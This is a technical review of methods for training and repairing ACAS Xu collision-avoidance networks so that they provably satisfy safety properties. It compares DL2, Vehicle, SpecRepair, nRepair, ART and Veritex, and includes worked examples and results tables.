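Each of these penalties is evaluated at a single input, but a property covers a whole box of inputs. Evaluating the penalty only at the training points takes the least computation. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2024), in *Comparing differentiable logics for learning with logical constraints*, report that this had little effect in their earlier experiments, because the datasets did not necessarily contain enough violations to learn from. It looks even less promising for the smallest ACAS Xu boxes. Each network's share of the downsampled table is about 2.7 million states, and φ5's box is so small that it probably contains none of them unless the table is far denser there than elsewhere.

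Drawing random points from inside the box solves that problem, but they can easily miss a violation in a small corner. With their 2025 framework, Flinkow and colleagues trained a small network to steer a gliding drone and tested a rule that the drone must pitch down when it is far above its path. When trained without any property loss, the network obeyed the rule at 96.9% of random test points but at only 34.4% of the points produced by a search for violations.

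The usual search is projected gradient descent. With the weights fixed, it starts at a random point in the region, computes how the penalty changes with the inputs, and moves the inputs a small step in the direction that increases the penalty. If an input leaves its permitted range, the search moves it back to the nearest limit. In φ5's box, for example, θ must lie between 0.2 and 0.4, so a step to 0.43 becomes 0.4. After a number of steps, training changes the weights to reduce the loss at the worst point found, and the search begins again on the changed network. For the drone, Flinkow and colleagues used 50 steps and 80 random restarts.

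The clipped penalty max(0, a − b) works poorly for this search because it is zero wherever the property holds, so it gives no direction toward a violation from a safe point. The unclipped difference a − b still varies when it is negative. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues search with such an unclipped margin and clip it only in the training loss. They also use a global optimiser, which compares many parts of the box instead of following gradients. They found that training on the largest violation led to more successful repairs than stopping at the first.

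### Searching a box instead of a cube

Researchers developed this kind of training for images, where the usual requirement is that small changes to a picture don't change its label. The search region is a cube centred on a training image, in which every pixel may change by up to the same amount ε. The box for an ACAS Xu property has fixed limits that don't depend on any training point, and its sides have very different lengths.

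After normalisation, the input box for φ5 is about 0.33 long in the intruder's speed and about 0.0008 long in its heading, a ratio of more than 400 to 1. The largest cube that fits inside the box would cover less than a ten-millionth of its volume. A cube large enough to contain the box would span about 120 degrees in the direction to the intruder, and φ5 wouldn't apply to most of the encounters in it. Training on those encounters would teach the network to advise a hard right turn where the property doesn't require one.

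The 2025 framework replaces the cube with a hyper-rectangle, a box with its own lower and upper limit for each input. The search samples its starting points from this box and projects each input back within its limits. Flinkow and colleagues also give rules for building the region from a logical formula. "And" intersects boxes, "or" unites them, and "not" takes the complement. φ6, whose θ range has two parts, therefore becomes two boxes. DL2 had already allowed box constraints, but its experiments used only regions centred on data points.

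This covers all ten ACAS Xu properties because their limits are constants. It would not cover a rule such as "the distance must exceed ten times the speed", where the limit on one input depends on another. Flinkow and colleagues had this problem with the drone and had to replace some of its rules with simpler ones.

The paper uses φ2 to show how its framework would represent an ACAS Xu property, but it doesn't train an ACAS Xu network because the lookup table is unpublished. It does train a drone controller, and one rule required a moderate output when the drone was near its path at a suitable angle. The ordinary network broke this rule at every point searched, while the network trained with DL2 obeyed it at 95.3% of them. With DL2, the typical control error nearly tripled, from about 3% of the output's range to about 9%. The results for the rule come from attacks that search for violations,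 and the paper reports no verifier results for the drone network.

### Adding the table back in

A network trained only on φ5 could satisfy it by advising a strong right turn everywhere. The full loss therefore has a second part that keeps the network close to the table:

total loss = λ × (average imitation error over the table) + (1 − λ) × (largest penalty over the box)

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1. If there are several properties, each adds its own penalty over its own box. If the table is not available, the original network's outputs can be used instead.

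The simplest imitation error is the squared difference between the network's scores and the table's. Julian and colleagues trained their networks with an asymmetric version, which multiplies the squared error by a fixed factor k when the network scores the best advisory too low or any other advisory too high. In their convention, the best advisory is the one with the highest score. Suppose the table gives the best advisory 10.0 and the runner-up 9.8. A network that predicts 10.3 and 9.5 gives the right advice, and one that predicts 9.7 and 10.1 gives the wrong advice, but both have a total squared error of 0.18. The asymmetric loss leaves the first error at 0.18 and raises the second to 0.18k.

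The published ACAS Xu networks choose the advisory with the lowest score, so the loss's two penalty directions have to be swapped. Otherwise the loss would penalize harmless errors most and errors that change the advice least. Even with the right signs, the asymmetry helps little with φ2, which concerns the worst advisory rather than the best.

The weight λ is hard to choose because too small a value leaves violations in place, while too large a value makes the network lose accuracy on the table. The right value also changes during training. In the two examples above, halving every violation cuts φ5's DL2 penalty from 0.4 to 0.2 but cuts φ2's from 0.3168 to 0.0198. A weight that suits φ2 at the start may therefore be far too small later, and one shared weight is unlikely to suit both properties.

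Researchers have tried several ways around this:

- Bauer-Marquart and colleagues give each counterexample a weight of 1 and double it after every round of retraining in which that counterexample survives. When they ran DL2 for comparison, they tried five fixed weights from 0.01 to 0.5, and DL2 still repaired only three of 36 ACAS Xu cases.
- Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan use GradNorm, an algorithm that adjusts the weights during training. Their earlier comparison of logics had been unfair, they write, because a weight that was difficult to tune had kept the logics from performing at their best.
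- Flinkow and Capucci's team set the property weight in proportion to the ratio of the two gradients' lengths. If the imitation gradient has length 0.2 and the property gradient has length 4, a weight of 0.05 makes them pull equally hard.

Balancing the two loss terms doesn't determine how much accuracy to give up for a property. An image experiment from the 2025 framework used GradNorm throughout. Networks trained with DL2 withstood 92.4% of attacks, and those trained with a fuzzy logic (one that grades truth from 0 to 1) withstood 93.0%. Accuracy fell from 99.3% to 97.0% with DL2, but to 87.5% with the fuzzy logic. For a collision-avoidance system, someone who understands the consequences of wrong advice has to decide how large a drop is acceptable.

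### Vehicle: one specification for training and checking

It is easy to make mistakes when writing these losses by hand. The 2025 framework's formula for φ2's box lists the intruder's maximum speed, 60 feet per second, as a lower limit, so a search that followed the formula would cover fast intruders instead of the slow ones the property concerns. The property must also be written in another format for the verifier, which can introduce more mistakes. If the two versions differ, the verifier checks a different property from the one used in training.

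*Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2024) describes a specification language of the same name, whose compiler turns one property into both a loss function for training and queries for Marabou. The user writes the property in ordinary units, such as feet and radians, and supplies the formula that normalises the inputs. To produce the loss, the compiler separates the conditions on the inputs, which become the region to sample, from the conditions on the outputs, which become the penalty under DL2 or one of several other logics. To produce the queries, it negates the property, rewrites it in the network's normalised units, and splits it into several queries if necessary. The user gets Marabou's counterexamples in the original units. A later version of the paper reports a machine-checked proof that the loss and the queries are logically equivalent "in some general sense".

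The Vehicle tutorial uses φ3 as its introductory example. Marabou finds a counterexample to the property on the published network N(1,7), which is unsurprising because N(1,7) is one of three networks that φ3's original definition excludes. The counterexample lies slightly outside the property's region, presumably because of rounding: its intruder heading is 3.099997, and φ3 requires at least 3.10.

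The same example shows that using a single specification doesn't protect against errors in the specification itself. The tutorial centres the ownship's speed on 650 and divides by 1,200, as if speeds ranged from 0 to 1,200. But 650 is the midpoint of 100 to 1,200, the range that Katz and colleagues give for this input, and that range is 1,100 wide. If the published networks were trained with 1,100, the tutorial's query covers true speeds from about 952 to 1,154 feet per second instead of the 980 to 1,200 that φ3 specifies. Vehicle would compile this error into both the loss and the query, so the network would be trained on the wrong region and Marabou would check that same region without revealing the error. It is safer to load the normalisation constants from the file used in training, as *Vancomycert* (2026) does in a Vehicle specification for a drug-dosing network.

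There seems to be no published result for an ACAS Xu network trained with Vehicle. The tutorial only verifies an existing ACAS Xu network. Its chapter on training, *Property-Driven Training*, has a toy example that fits a line through three points and weights the task loss and the property loss at 0.5 each. Daggitt and colleagues' worked example is a car that has to stay on the road in a crosswind, and Flinkow and Capucci's team also used Vehicle for the image classifiers they checked with Marabou. These examples show that Vehicle can be used to get from a specification to a verified network on other problems, but they are little evidence of how many ACAS Xu properties it could make provable.

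### Why zero loss is not a proof

Daggitt and colleagues say that training with such a loss does not guarantee the property, and that finding a method that would is an open problem. Fischer's team proved that DL2's loss is zero exactly when the constraint holds. A clipped penalty at a few points can be exactly zero, as with COC and WL in the φ5 example, so Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026) go too far in *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* when they object that this result is of little use because the loss never reaches exactly zero in practice. The bigger difficulty is that, for a property about a whole box, the theorem needs the loss at the true worst point, and training cannot establish that it has found that point.

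A variant of the small network from the first section shows how the search can fail. It has one input x and two ReLU units, p = max(0, x) and q = max(0, −x), and its output is now y = p + 0.5q. The property that y ≤ 0.95 for every x between −1 and 1 is false, because y exceeds 0.95 when x is above 0.95, which is 2.5% of the interval. Ten random points have about a 78% chance of all missing this part, in which case the loss is zero.

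Gradient search does better, but it can also miss the violation. From x = 0.3, it climbs to x = 1 and finds the violation. From x = −0.3, it climbs to x = −1, where y is only 0.5, and stops because every permitted step lowers y. Half of all starting points end this way. Twenty random restarts would almost certainly find the violation in this network, but an ACAS Xu network has five inputs and 300 ReLU units, and nobody knows in advance what share of starting points leads to a violation. That share could be so small that 80 restarts would all miss.

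A verifier's result doesn't depend on starting points. Using the case split from the earlier example, it would find a counterexample such as x = 0.96. If the limit were 1.05, it would prove the property for every x.

An input inside the box with a clearly positive penalty is a counterexample, so it disproves the property. To prove the property from zero penalties at a finite set of points, we would also need a bound on how much the scores can change between those points. Some training methods compute such bounds over the whole box and penalise the bounds instead of individual points.

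## What happened when the published networks were fine-tuned with property losses?

Fine-tuning continues the training of a network that already works, here with a property loss added. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues ran the main experiment of this kind on ACAS Xu. They collected 36 cases in which a published network violates a property and retrained the networks with DL2 and with their own tool, SpecRepair. They then checked the properties with the verifier ERAN, not Marabou. SpecRepair made the property provable in 28 cases and DL2 in three. All of these were on φ2, the property about the worst-ranked advisory.

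### How SpecRepair removes a violation

SpecRepair alternates between searching for violations and retraining:

1. A global optimiser searches the property's box for the input with the largest violation.
2. SpecRepair adds a penalty for that input to the ordinary training loss and retrains the network, doubling the penalty's weight until the violation is gone.
3. The optimiser searches the box again, and any new counterexample leads to another round of retraining.
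4. Once the search finds nothing, ERAN tries to prove the property. If ERAN finds a counterexample that the search missed, retraining resumes.

Verification is slow, so SpecRepair runs the verifier, ERAN, only at the end, and typically only once. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues compared three optimisers to search for violations of φ2. Differential evolution was the fastest, but they chose SHGO because it found larger violations with few runs of the network.

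A simplified example shows the effect of doubling the penalty weight, μ. Suppose that at some input the COC score is 1.2 above all the others, so φ2 fails with a margin of −1.2, and that training can set this margin, t, directly. Moving away from the original network adds (t + 1.2)² to the loss, and a violation adds μ × (−t) while t is negative. With μ = 1, the total loss is lowest at t = −0.7, so φ2 still fails. With μ = 2 the minimum is at −0.2, and with μ = 4 it is at exactly 0, where φ2 just holds.

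Retraining therefore tends to stop when the outputs being corrected only just satisfy the property. This keeps the change to the network small, but a nearby input can easily still violate the property, so SpecRepair may need several rounds of search and retraining.

### The 36 cases

Thirty-three of the 36 cases are violations of φ2, each on a different network. These networks are the ones listed by Dong's team, except for N(5,3), which is not included here. The other three cases are φ7 on N(1,9), φ8 on N(2,9), and a combination of five properties (φ1, φ2, φ3, φ4 and φ8) on N(2,9).

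Because the lookup table is unpublished, Bauer-Marquart and colleagues sampled inputs uniformly and used the original network's scores as targets. "Agreement" therefore means agreement with the original network, including any mistakes it makes, not with the table. Each tool had three hours per case. DL2 repaired three cases, counting a case as repaired if any of its five weights worked.

The comparison also included nRepair, Dong and colleagues' method, which does no retraining. It divides the property's input region into pieces and makes a modified copy of the network for each piece where the property fails. For each copy, it finds the neuron that contributes most to the violation and changes that neuron's output, repeating this until the verifier accepts the copy. At run time, a gate sends each input in one of these pieces to the matching copy. The original network handles all other inputs.

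| Method | Proved | Failed | Unknown | Timed out | Median agreement | Median score error | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecRepair | 28 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 99.5% | 0.1 | 9.6 minutes |
| nRepair | 29 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 87.6% | 1996.1 | 10 seconds |
| DL2 | 3 | 33 | 0 | 0 | 93.4% | 6.03 | 3 hours |

The score error is the mean absolute difference between the repaired network's scores and the original's. Agreement and score error cover only the repaired networks, so DL2's medians are based on three networks. DL2's time is the total for its five runs. A fourth method, minimal modification, uses Marabou to change the weights directly. It repaired no networks within the time limit.

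Dong and colleagues had reported a higher success rate for nRepair on ACAS Xu, 98.46%, averaging 6.5 minutes per network. That percentage can't come from 36 cases, since 35 out of 36 is 97.2% and the next possible rate is 100%. They were probably counting something else, such as individual pieces of a region, so the two rates aren't comparable.

### Which properties became provable?

| Property | Cases | SpecRepair | nRepair | DL2 |
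|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ2 | 33 | 28 proved, 1 unknown, 4 timed out | 29 proved, 4 timed out | 3 proved, 30 failed |
| φ7 on N(1,9) | 1 | Unknown | Timed out | Failed |
| φ8 on N(2,9) | 1 | Timed out | Unknown | Failed |
| Five properties on N(2,9) | 1 | Timed out | Timed out | Failed |

DL2's three successes were N(2,2), N(2,7) and N(4,3). SpecRepair failed on five φ2 cases: N(2,5), N(2,6), N(3,6), N(3,9) and N(5,5). nRepair repaired all five, and SpecRepair repaired the four that nRepair failed on. At least one of the two methods therefore worked on each φ2 case, which suggests that the failures came from the tools and the time limit rather than from networks that can't satisfy φ2.

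No method produced a proof of φ7, φ8 or the combination. φ2 covers about 0.02% of the input space by volume, while φ7 covers all of it, so φ7 requires the network to behave correctly over a region about 5,000 times as large. This makes both the search and the proof harder. The failure on the combination adds little information and doesn't show that the five properties conflict, because the combination includes φ8 on N(2,9), which no method had led to a proof of even when it was the only property.

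SpecRepair's "unknown" on φ7 is more hopeful than a timeout, because SpecRepair runs ERAN only after its own search has stopped finding counterexamples. The retrained N(1,9) may well satisfy φ7. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues left ERAN's internal time limit at its default and note that a longer limit could avoid "unknown" results. If the retrained network still exists, a current verifier might quickly determine whether it satisfies the property.

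The 28 and 29 proofs are good evidence that these methods can make a network meet a condition throughout a small region. But all of the proofs are for φ2, which a network can satisfy without changing its advice, so they are weak evidence that the methods make the advice safer.

### Did the repaired networks still give the same advice?

At SpecRepair's median agreement of 99.5%, the advice changed for 0.5% of test inputs. That share of the input space is about 25 times the size of φ2's whole region, so if the test inputs were spread evenly over the space, nearly all the changed advice was in encounters that φ2 doesn't cover. This is a normal side effect of retraining because the weights are shared across all inputs, and a correction in one region also shifts the scores elsewhere.

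nRepair shouldn't have this side effect, and that makes its 87.6% hard to explain. Its gate leaves the original network in charge outside the property's region, so a φ2 repair can change the advice on at most 0.02% of evenly spread inputs. Agreement should then be above 99.9%. Perhaps the comparison tested the modified copies without their gates, or drew its test inputs from a smaller region. Dong and colleagues reported 97.51% agreement, but that figure also includes image classifiers. Either way, the 87.6% is poor evidence that nRepair damages the network more than SpecRepair does.

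A simpler explanation for the very large score errors, which Bauer-Marquart and colleagues also give, is that nRepair takes into account only which advisory wins, not its score. DL2's built-in training loss probably has a similar effect because it uses cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, which depends only on the differences between the scores. Adding 100 to all five scores would leave both the cross-entropy and the advice unchanged but raise the score error by about 100.

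In the per-case results, SpecRepair's 14.5% agreement on N(2,7) looks like a misprint, because its score error there is only 0.15, while DL2 has 89.5% agreement on the same network with a score error of 5.97. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023), a later study with two of the same authors, also reports 14.5% agreement on N(2,7), with a score error of 0.16, when SpecRepair's own search supplied the counterexamples. When a verifier supplied them instead, agreement was 99.5% and the score error was 0.17.

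So the figure is probably real, or at least not a typing error. The most likely cause is near ties between the advisories' scores. N(2,7) handles encounters with 60 seconds left before the aircraft lose vertical separation, so there is often little urgency, and two advisories could have almost equal scores over much of the input space. If COC were ahead by 0.02 across most inputs, a shift of 0.05 in one score could reverse the advice on all of them. One could test this by counting the inputs where the original network's two best scores are less than about 0.3 apart.

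If the 14.5% figure is right, SpecRepair produced a network that provably satisfies φ2 but gives different advice from the original on more than 85% of inputs. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues count it among the 28 successes, and one such network barely changes the median agreement. For a safety-critical system, the lowest agreement in each set of repairs would be more useful than the median.

### Why did DL2 repair only three cases?

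Bauer-Marquart and colleagues suggest that DL2 failed because its code has the cross-entropy loss built in and stops only after a large number of training iterations. They tested the first part of this explanation by replacing cross-entropy with a task loss, and DL2 then repaired nothing. Cross-entropy may still explain why the scores drifted.

The effect of the missing stopping rule is harder to judge. Because DL2's penalty requires no margin, a network could satisfy φ2 halfway through training and later violate it. Running the verifier on networks saved during training would show whether this happened, but there seems to be no published test of this kind.

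A loss evaluated at single points can produce provable networks, so single-point evaluation alone doesn't explain DL2's poor result. SpecRepair also penalises single points, and it obtained 28 proofs in the same experiment. In a separate task, Bauer-Marquart and colleagues tried to make image classifiers robust to small changes around one image at a time, with 100 cases on each of two networks. On CIFAR10 (small colour photographs), DL2 made all 100 cases provable and SpecRepair 88, although DL2's networks were less accurate (a median of 61.8% against 69.6%). On MNIST (handwritten digits), DL2 made only ten cases provable and SpecRepair all 100.

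DL2's 33 failures on ACAS Xu are in a separate category from "unknown" results and timeouts, which presumably means that ERAN found actual counterexamples. DL2 had no unknowns or timeouts, so it doesn't seem to have produced safe networks that ERAN was too weak to verify.

The main problem is probably the search for violations during training. DL2 normally looks for violating inputs by following gradients. Boetius and colleagues tried this kind of search, with ten random starting points, on ACAS Xu networks that all violate φ2, and it generally failed to find any counterexamples. If DL2's search also failed, its property loss would have been zero for most of the training and would have done little to change the networks. DL2's clipped penalty makes this more likely because it is flat wherever the property holds. SpecRepair avoids the problem by using a global optimiser.

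The weight on the property loss may also have been wrong. Its effect was erratic in the MNIST cases. Of the ten cases that DL2 repaired there, a weight of 0.2 worked in six and 0.5 in three, but 0.1, the weight tried between 0.05 and 0.2, worked in none. A log of DL2's property loss during training on ACAS Xu would help separate the two explanations. A loss near zero on a network that still violates φ2 would suggest that the search was at fault, while a loss that stayed clearly positive would suggest a problem with the weight or the optimiser.

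Later results from Maynooth University support the view that the details of the loss matter. For a 2025 poster, *Property-driven Machine Learning with Differentiable Logics*, Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan trained networks to recognise the visible faces of a die, with the rule that a network must never report two opposite faces at once, and used Marabou as the verifier. With DL2, the rule held for all 69 test images under random changes and for 37.7% of them under a gradient attack, but Marabou verified it for 0 of 49. The 49 is probably the number of images on which Marabou reached an answer. If so, and if both checks allowed the same changes, the attack missed violations on at least six of the 26 images that withstood it. Marabou also verified the rule for 0 of 65 with each of two fuzzy logics, but for 66 of 66 with the team's own smooth logic, even though that training also used single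 points found by gradient search. The smooth logic may have done so much better because its penalty includes a margin and doesn't drop to zero as soon as the rule holds. This was one small image task, so it's uncertain whether the same loss would work on ACAS Xu.

### Does SpecRepair need the worst counterexample?

SpecRepair's search looks for the largest violation, which takes longer than finding just any violation. Boetius and colleagues tested whether the extra effort is worthwhile. They repaired φ2 on all 34 networks that violate it, this time including N(5,3), and kept the three-hour limit. The retraining method was SpecRepair's, with a smaller starting penalty weight (1/16) and a required margin of 0.0001. They compared three sources of counterexamples:

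- an "optimal" verifier, a version of ERAN that searches the whole box and returns the worst counterexample;
- an "early-exit" verifier, the same program set to stop at the first counterexample it finds;
- SpecAttack, the search from SpecRepair, with the early-exit verifier taking over once SpecAttack finds nothing more.

| Source of counterexamples | Proved | Timed out | Median agreement | Median score error |
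|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal verifier | 28 | 6 | 99.6% | 0.10 |
| Early-exit verifier | 34 | 0 | 99.5% | 0.11 |
| SpecAttack, then early-exit | 34 | 0 | 99.6% | 0.11 |

The study measured agreement with the original network on a grid of more than 24 million inputs per network. It first removed the inputs where the original violated φ2, so correcting those violations didn't count as disagreement.

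The optimal verifier, which finds the worst counterexamples, more often needed fewer rounds of repair. But each round took longer, and the early-exit verifier was faster overall in most cases. The optimal verifier failed six times, each time on a network that the other two approaches repaired within three hours.

SpecAttack found counterexamples about ten times as fast as the early-exit verifier, but the speedup for the whole repair was smaller. Repairs that used it sometimes needed more rounds, and the final proof sometimes took longer on the resulting networks. The choice of training points therefore also affects how long the proof takes.

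Repair with the early-exit verifier led to a proof of φ2 on all five networks where SpecRepair had failed in the earlier experiment. Boetius and colleagues attribute the higher success rate to improvements in how their program works with the verifier. So fine-tuning with a penalty at single points can make φ2 provable on every network that violates it. The study didn't attempt φ7 or φ8.

### Is the repair loop guaranteed to end?

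Removing one counterexample can create another, so in principle SpecRepair could continue forever. Boetius and colleagues analysed an idealised version of the loop, in which each round finds the weights that minimise the ordinary training loss while removing all the counterexamples found so far. If this loop ends, the resulting network satisfies the property and has the lowest ordinary training loss of any network that does. Actual training doesn't guarantee this, because gradient descent may not find the weights with the lowest loss.

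For a linear model with a linear property, they proved that the loop ends if the search returns the worst counterexample. The worst violation is then always at a corner of the box, and a box over five inputs has only 32 corners. The loop keeps each corrected corner correct, so it eventually runs out of corners to correct. They proved a similar result for a single ReLU unit.

This argument doesn't apply to a full ReLU network, because the worst violation can be anywhere inside the box and can move whenever the weights change. It is still unknown whether the loop always ends for a network with a bounded input region, as in ACAS Xu.

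If the input region has no bounds, the loop can run forever. In a simplified version of the paper's counterexample, the model has one adjustable number θ and must satisfy max(0, θ − x) + max(0, −θ) ≥ 1 for every real x. Setting θ = −1 works for all x, but the training loss is lower when θ is zero or more. With θ = 0, the property fails at x = 0, so the loop raises θ to 1. The property then fails at x = 1, so the loop raises θ to 2. Each correction moves θ further from the solutions, which all have θ ≤ −1.

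The loop can also fail on a bounded region if the verifier returns arbitrary counterexamples. Suppose the model is y = θ − x, y must be at least 0 for every x between 0 and 1, and training keeps θ as close to 0 as the counterexamples allow. A search for the worst counterexample returns x = 1, and one correction gives the right answer, θ = 1. But a verifier that stops at the first counterexample it finds could return x = 1/6, then 1/4, then 3/10, and so on, staying below 1/2. Training would raise θ just enough to fix each one, so θ would approach 1/2 and never reach 1.

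The early-exit verifier is riskier in theory, but repair with it succeeded on all 34 networks in the ACAS Xu experiment. Boetius and colleagues saw no sign of endless loops in any of their experiments. Failed repairs either ran out of time or couldn't remove a particular counterexample. The sequence in the example above requires a verifier that keeps returning the least helpful inputs, which real verifiers probably don't do very often.

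### A proposal to measure both safety and fidelity to the table

These experiments compare each retrained network only with the original, so they can't show whether retraining moved it closer to the lookup table or further away. In 2023, Kheterpal and Jeannin's *Towards a study of performance for safe neural network training* proposed an experiment at the University of Michigan that would measure this directly. They planned to train ACAS Xu networks with and without safety constraints, then compare the number of properties verified, the loss relative to the lookup table, and the training time.

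The first of the three proposed training methods adds a penalty based on the distance between the regions where the network gives each advisory and the regions where that advisory is safe. The second allows unsafe behaviour for a fixed number of training steps, called the "exploration budget". If the network violates a property after that, training restarts from the last safe set of weights. The third uses a verifier's bounds to change the final layer's weights directly, to keep the outputs within a safe range.

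Kheterpal and Jeannin's main concern was that safety constraints might keep training near its starting point. Gradient descent often passes through poor networks before reaching good ones, and requiring every intermediate network to be safe could stop it from reaching them. The exploration budget addresses this, but it requires a safe set of weights to return to. That could be a problem for properties like φ7, which no method in the SpecRepair comparison proved.

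The final-layer method has a different weakness. Changing only one layer makes the repair much easier to compute, but Dong and colleagues had already argued that changes to the output layer often fail to correct networks like ACAS Xu's. The earlier layers may have mapped safe and unsafe inputs to nearly the same values, and no choice of final weights could then separate them.

The proposal describes the experiments as still in progress, and no results seem to have been published. Other groups would need the table, or a substitute for it, to run the same comparison.

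## Does penalising a whole input region work better than penalising single points?

A penalty at single points can drop to zero while the property still fails elsewhere in the input box, so DL2 and SpecRepair both need a verifier to check whether the training worked. The alternative is to compute bounds on the network's scores over the whole box and penalise those bounds. *ART* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) does this for ACAS Xu and reports that all 45 networks ended up satisfying their properties, including φ7 and φ8, which no method in the SpecRepair comparison made provable. Agreement with the original networks fell by about four percentage points.

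### Why a zero loss over a box is a proof

ART, short for abstraction refinement-guided training, repeats four steps:

1. It carries the limits of the input box forward through the network's layers, which gives a set of outputs that contains every output the network can produce in the box.
2. It measures how far the worst output in that set is from satisfying the property. For "and" and "or" it uses the min/max translation.
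3. It changes the weights to reduce this distance plus the ordinary training loss.
4. It cuts the pieces of the box with the largest distances in half, because bounds on smaller pieces are tighter.

Training ends successfully when the distance is zero on every piece and the ordinary loss is low enough.

The small network whose violation random sampling missed shows why this works. It has p = max(0, x), q = max(0, −x) and y = p + 0.5q, and the property y ≤ 0.95 for x between −1 and 1 is false. The output can be written as y = a·p + b·q, where a and b are trainable weights, currently 1 and 0.5. Over the whole interval, p and q each lie between 0 and 1, so y is at most a + b = 1.5. The loss is the excess over the limit, 1.5 − 0.95 = 0.55. Because the bound covers every x, it can't miss the violation as random points can.

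The loss has a derivative of 1 with respect to each weight, so gradient descent lowers both equally, to a = 0.725 and b = 0.225, where the loss reaches zero. Zero loss means a + b is at most 0.95, and y never exceeds a + b, so the property holds for every x in the interval.

A positive loss doesn't prove that the network violates the property. With a = 0.95 and b = 0.5, the property also holds, but the bound is 1.45 and the loss is 0.5. Training on the loose bound would penalise this network, although it is much closer to the original.

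Splitting the interval at x = 0 removes the problem. On the right half q is 0, so y is at most a, and the loss is 0.05. On the left half p is 0, so y is at most b, and the loss is zero. Gradient descent now lowers only a, from 1 to 0.95. The output at x = 1 changes by 0.05 instead of 0.275, and the outputs on the left half don't change. Loose bounds can therefore reduce accuracy as well as prevent proofs, and splitting can help with both.

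Lin and colleagues' worked example is a car's radar alarm with two inputs, two ReLU units and two outputs, Report and Ignore. Report must score higher than Ignore for any object ahead that isn't moving away. The initial bounds allow Ignore's score to exceed Report's by up to 11.875. Halving both input ranges lowers the largest bound to 9.125, while the true maximum for these weights is 6.375. After 11 rounds of training and splitting, ART had divided the region into 76 pieces and the loss was zero.

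For ACAS Xu, Lin and colleagues used tighter bounds from DeepPoly, which encloses each ReLU between straight lines, much as Marabou does. On the one-input network above, these lines give the exact maximum without splitting. In an ACAS Xu network, which has 300 ReLUs, the bounds loosen with each layer, so splitting still matters.

### ART's results on ACAS Xu

Lin and colleagues drew 10,000 training inputs and 5,000 test inputs uniformly from the input space and labelled them with the original networks' advice, so "accuracy" means agreement with the original network. They treated 36 networks as unsafe and nine as safe, and trained each on its own subset of the ten properties.

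ART split the boxes into up to 5,000 pieces before training, then split up to 200 more in each of at most 100 training rounds. It cut each piece along the side with the largest product of length and the loss's sensitivity to that input.

| Networks | Splitting | Proved safe | Lowest accuracy | Mean accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 unsafe | Yes | 100% | 90.38% | 96.10% | 98.70% |
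| 36 unsafe | No | 94.44% | 87.88% | 94.45% | 98.22% |
| 9 safe | Yes | 100% | 93.82% | 96.25% | 99.92% |
| 9 safe | No | 88.89% | 86.32% | 94.29% | 99.92% |

The 94.44% and 88.89% mean 34 of 36 networks and eight of nine. Splitting therefore made it possible to prove the last three networks, and it raised mean accuracy by nearly two points, as the small example would suggest. On a machine with a GPU, training took an average of 69 seconds per network with splitting and 58 without.

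φ7 is the most impressive case because its region is the whole input space of N(1,9). Even 25,000 pieces, the most that ART could have made, would divide each of the five inputs into fewer than eight intervals on average. Bounds over pieces that wide are usually loose. ART probably got its proof by making the network easier to bound, and some of the lost accuracy may have gone into that.

The safety counts were computed from the same bounds that ART used in training, not by a separate verifier. The argument behind them is sound, but a bug in the code for the bounds would affect both the training and the proof. Rounding errors could also affect both, because ART accepts a loss that is only just zero. Running a verifier such as α,β-CROWN on the 45 finished networks would be an easy way to check the counts.

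### Did training on regions beat training on points?

Lin and colleagues tested this on eight networks that together cover all ten properties. In one experiment they trained on 5,000 points sampled from the properties' regions. In the other they trained on counterexamples from the verifier ReluVal, and stopped after 20 rounds because they saw no further improvement. Both experiments also used the original training points, and both applied ART's distance function to single points.

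Both usually failed to enforce the properties and sometimes greatly reduced accuracy. Lin and colleagues conclude that it is difficult to produce safe networks with counterexample-guided training.

That conclusion is too broad, because Boetius and colleagues' counterexample loop later succeeded on every network that violates φ2. One likely reason is that the loop keeps raising the penalty on counterexamples that remain. Lin and colleagues describe no such adjustment, so their experiment may have compared a well-developed method for penalising regions with a weak one for penalising points.

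For φ2, penalising single points seems to work better if agreement with the original network matters most. ART was faster than SpecRepair (on different hardware), but it changed the advice on about 4% of test inputs, compared with about 0.5% for SpecRepair. For φ7 and φ8, penalising regions seems to work better. Boetius and colleagues didn't try their improved loop on these two properties, but it might also work on them.

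### Computing the unsafe region exactly

ART splits input regions because its bounds include outputs that the network can't produce. Veritex, which Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues describe in *Safety Verification and Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, can compute the exact set of outputs instead. *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (2020) contrasts this kind of analysis with Reluplex and Marabou, which determine only whether some output is unsafe. That is enough for verification, but the full set of unsafe outputs gives training more information.

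A ReLU network divides the property's input box into polytopes (flat-sided regions) and is linear on each one, because none of its units switches on or off inside it. The network maps each polytope to another polytope in the space of scores, and together these output polytopes contain exactly the scores it can produce for inputs in the box. Veritex finds the parts that overlap the unsafe region and traces them back to the inputs that cause them.

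In the one-input example with a = 1 and b = 0.5, the linear regions are the two halves of the interval. The left half produces outputs from 0 to 0.5 and the right half from 0 to 1. Outputs above 0.95 are unsafe, and they come from inputs above 0.95. Veritex would find these inputs without guessing where to split.

The repair method in *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis*, by Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues, builds its loss from the corners of these unsafe polytopes. For each corner, it finds the nearest safe output and sets a target slightly beyond it. In the earlier φ2 example, COC scores 5.0 and WR, the next highest, scores 4.6. The nearest output that satisfies φ2 has both at 4.8, so the target lowers COC and raises WR by a little over 0.2 each and leaves the other three scores unchanged.

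Yang and colleagues add up the distances for all the corners instead of using only the worst one. This avoids a search for the worst point, and the corners reflect the shape of the whole unsafe region. Veritex recomputes the unsafe region after every change to the weights, because the linear regions have moved. Training stops when no unsafe region remains. The proof comes from that last computation, so it also depends on Veritex's own analysis, but that analysis is a complete verification method rather than a set of loose bounds.

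The repair has two versions. One uses only the distance to safety and needs no training data. The other, called minimal repair, also uses the error on 10,000 sampled inputs to keep the network close to the original. Yang and colleagues count 35 unsafe networks, as do Dong and colleagues, and attribute the 36 reported elsewhere to rounding. Yang and colleagues report provably safe networks with negligible loss of performance and argue that ART's loose bounds reduce its accuracy.

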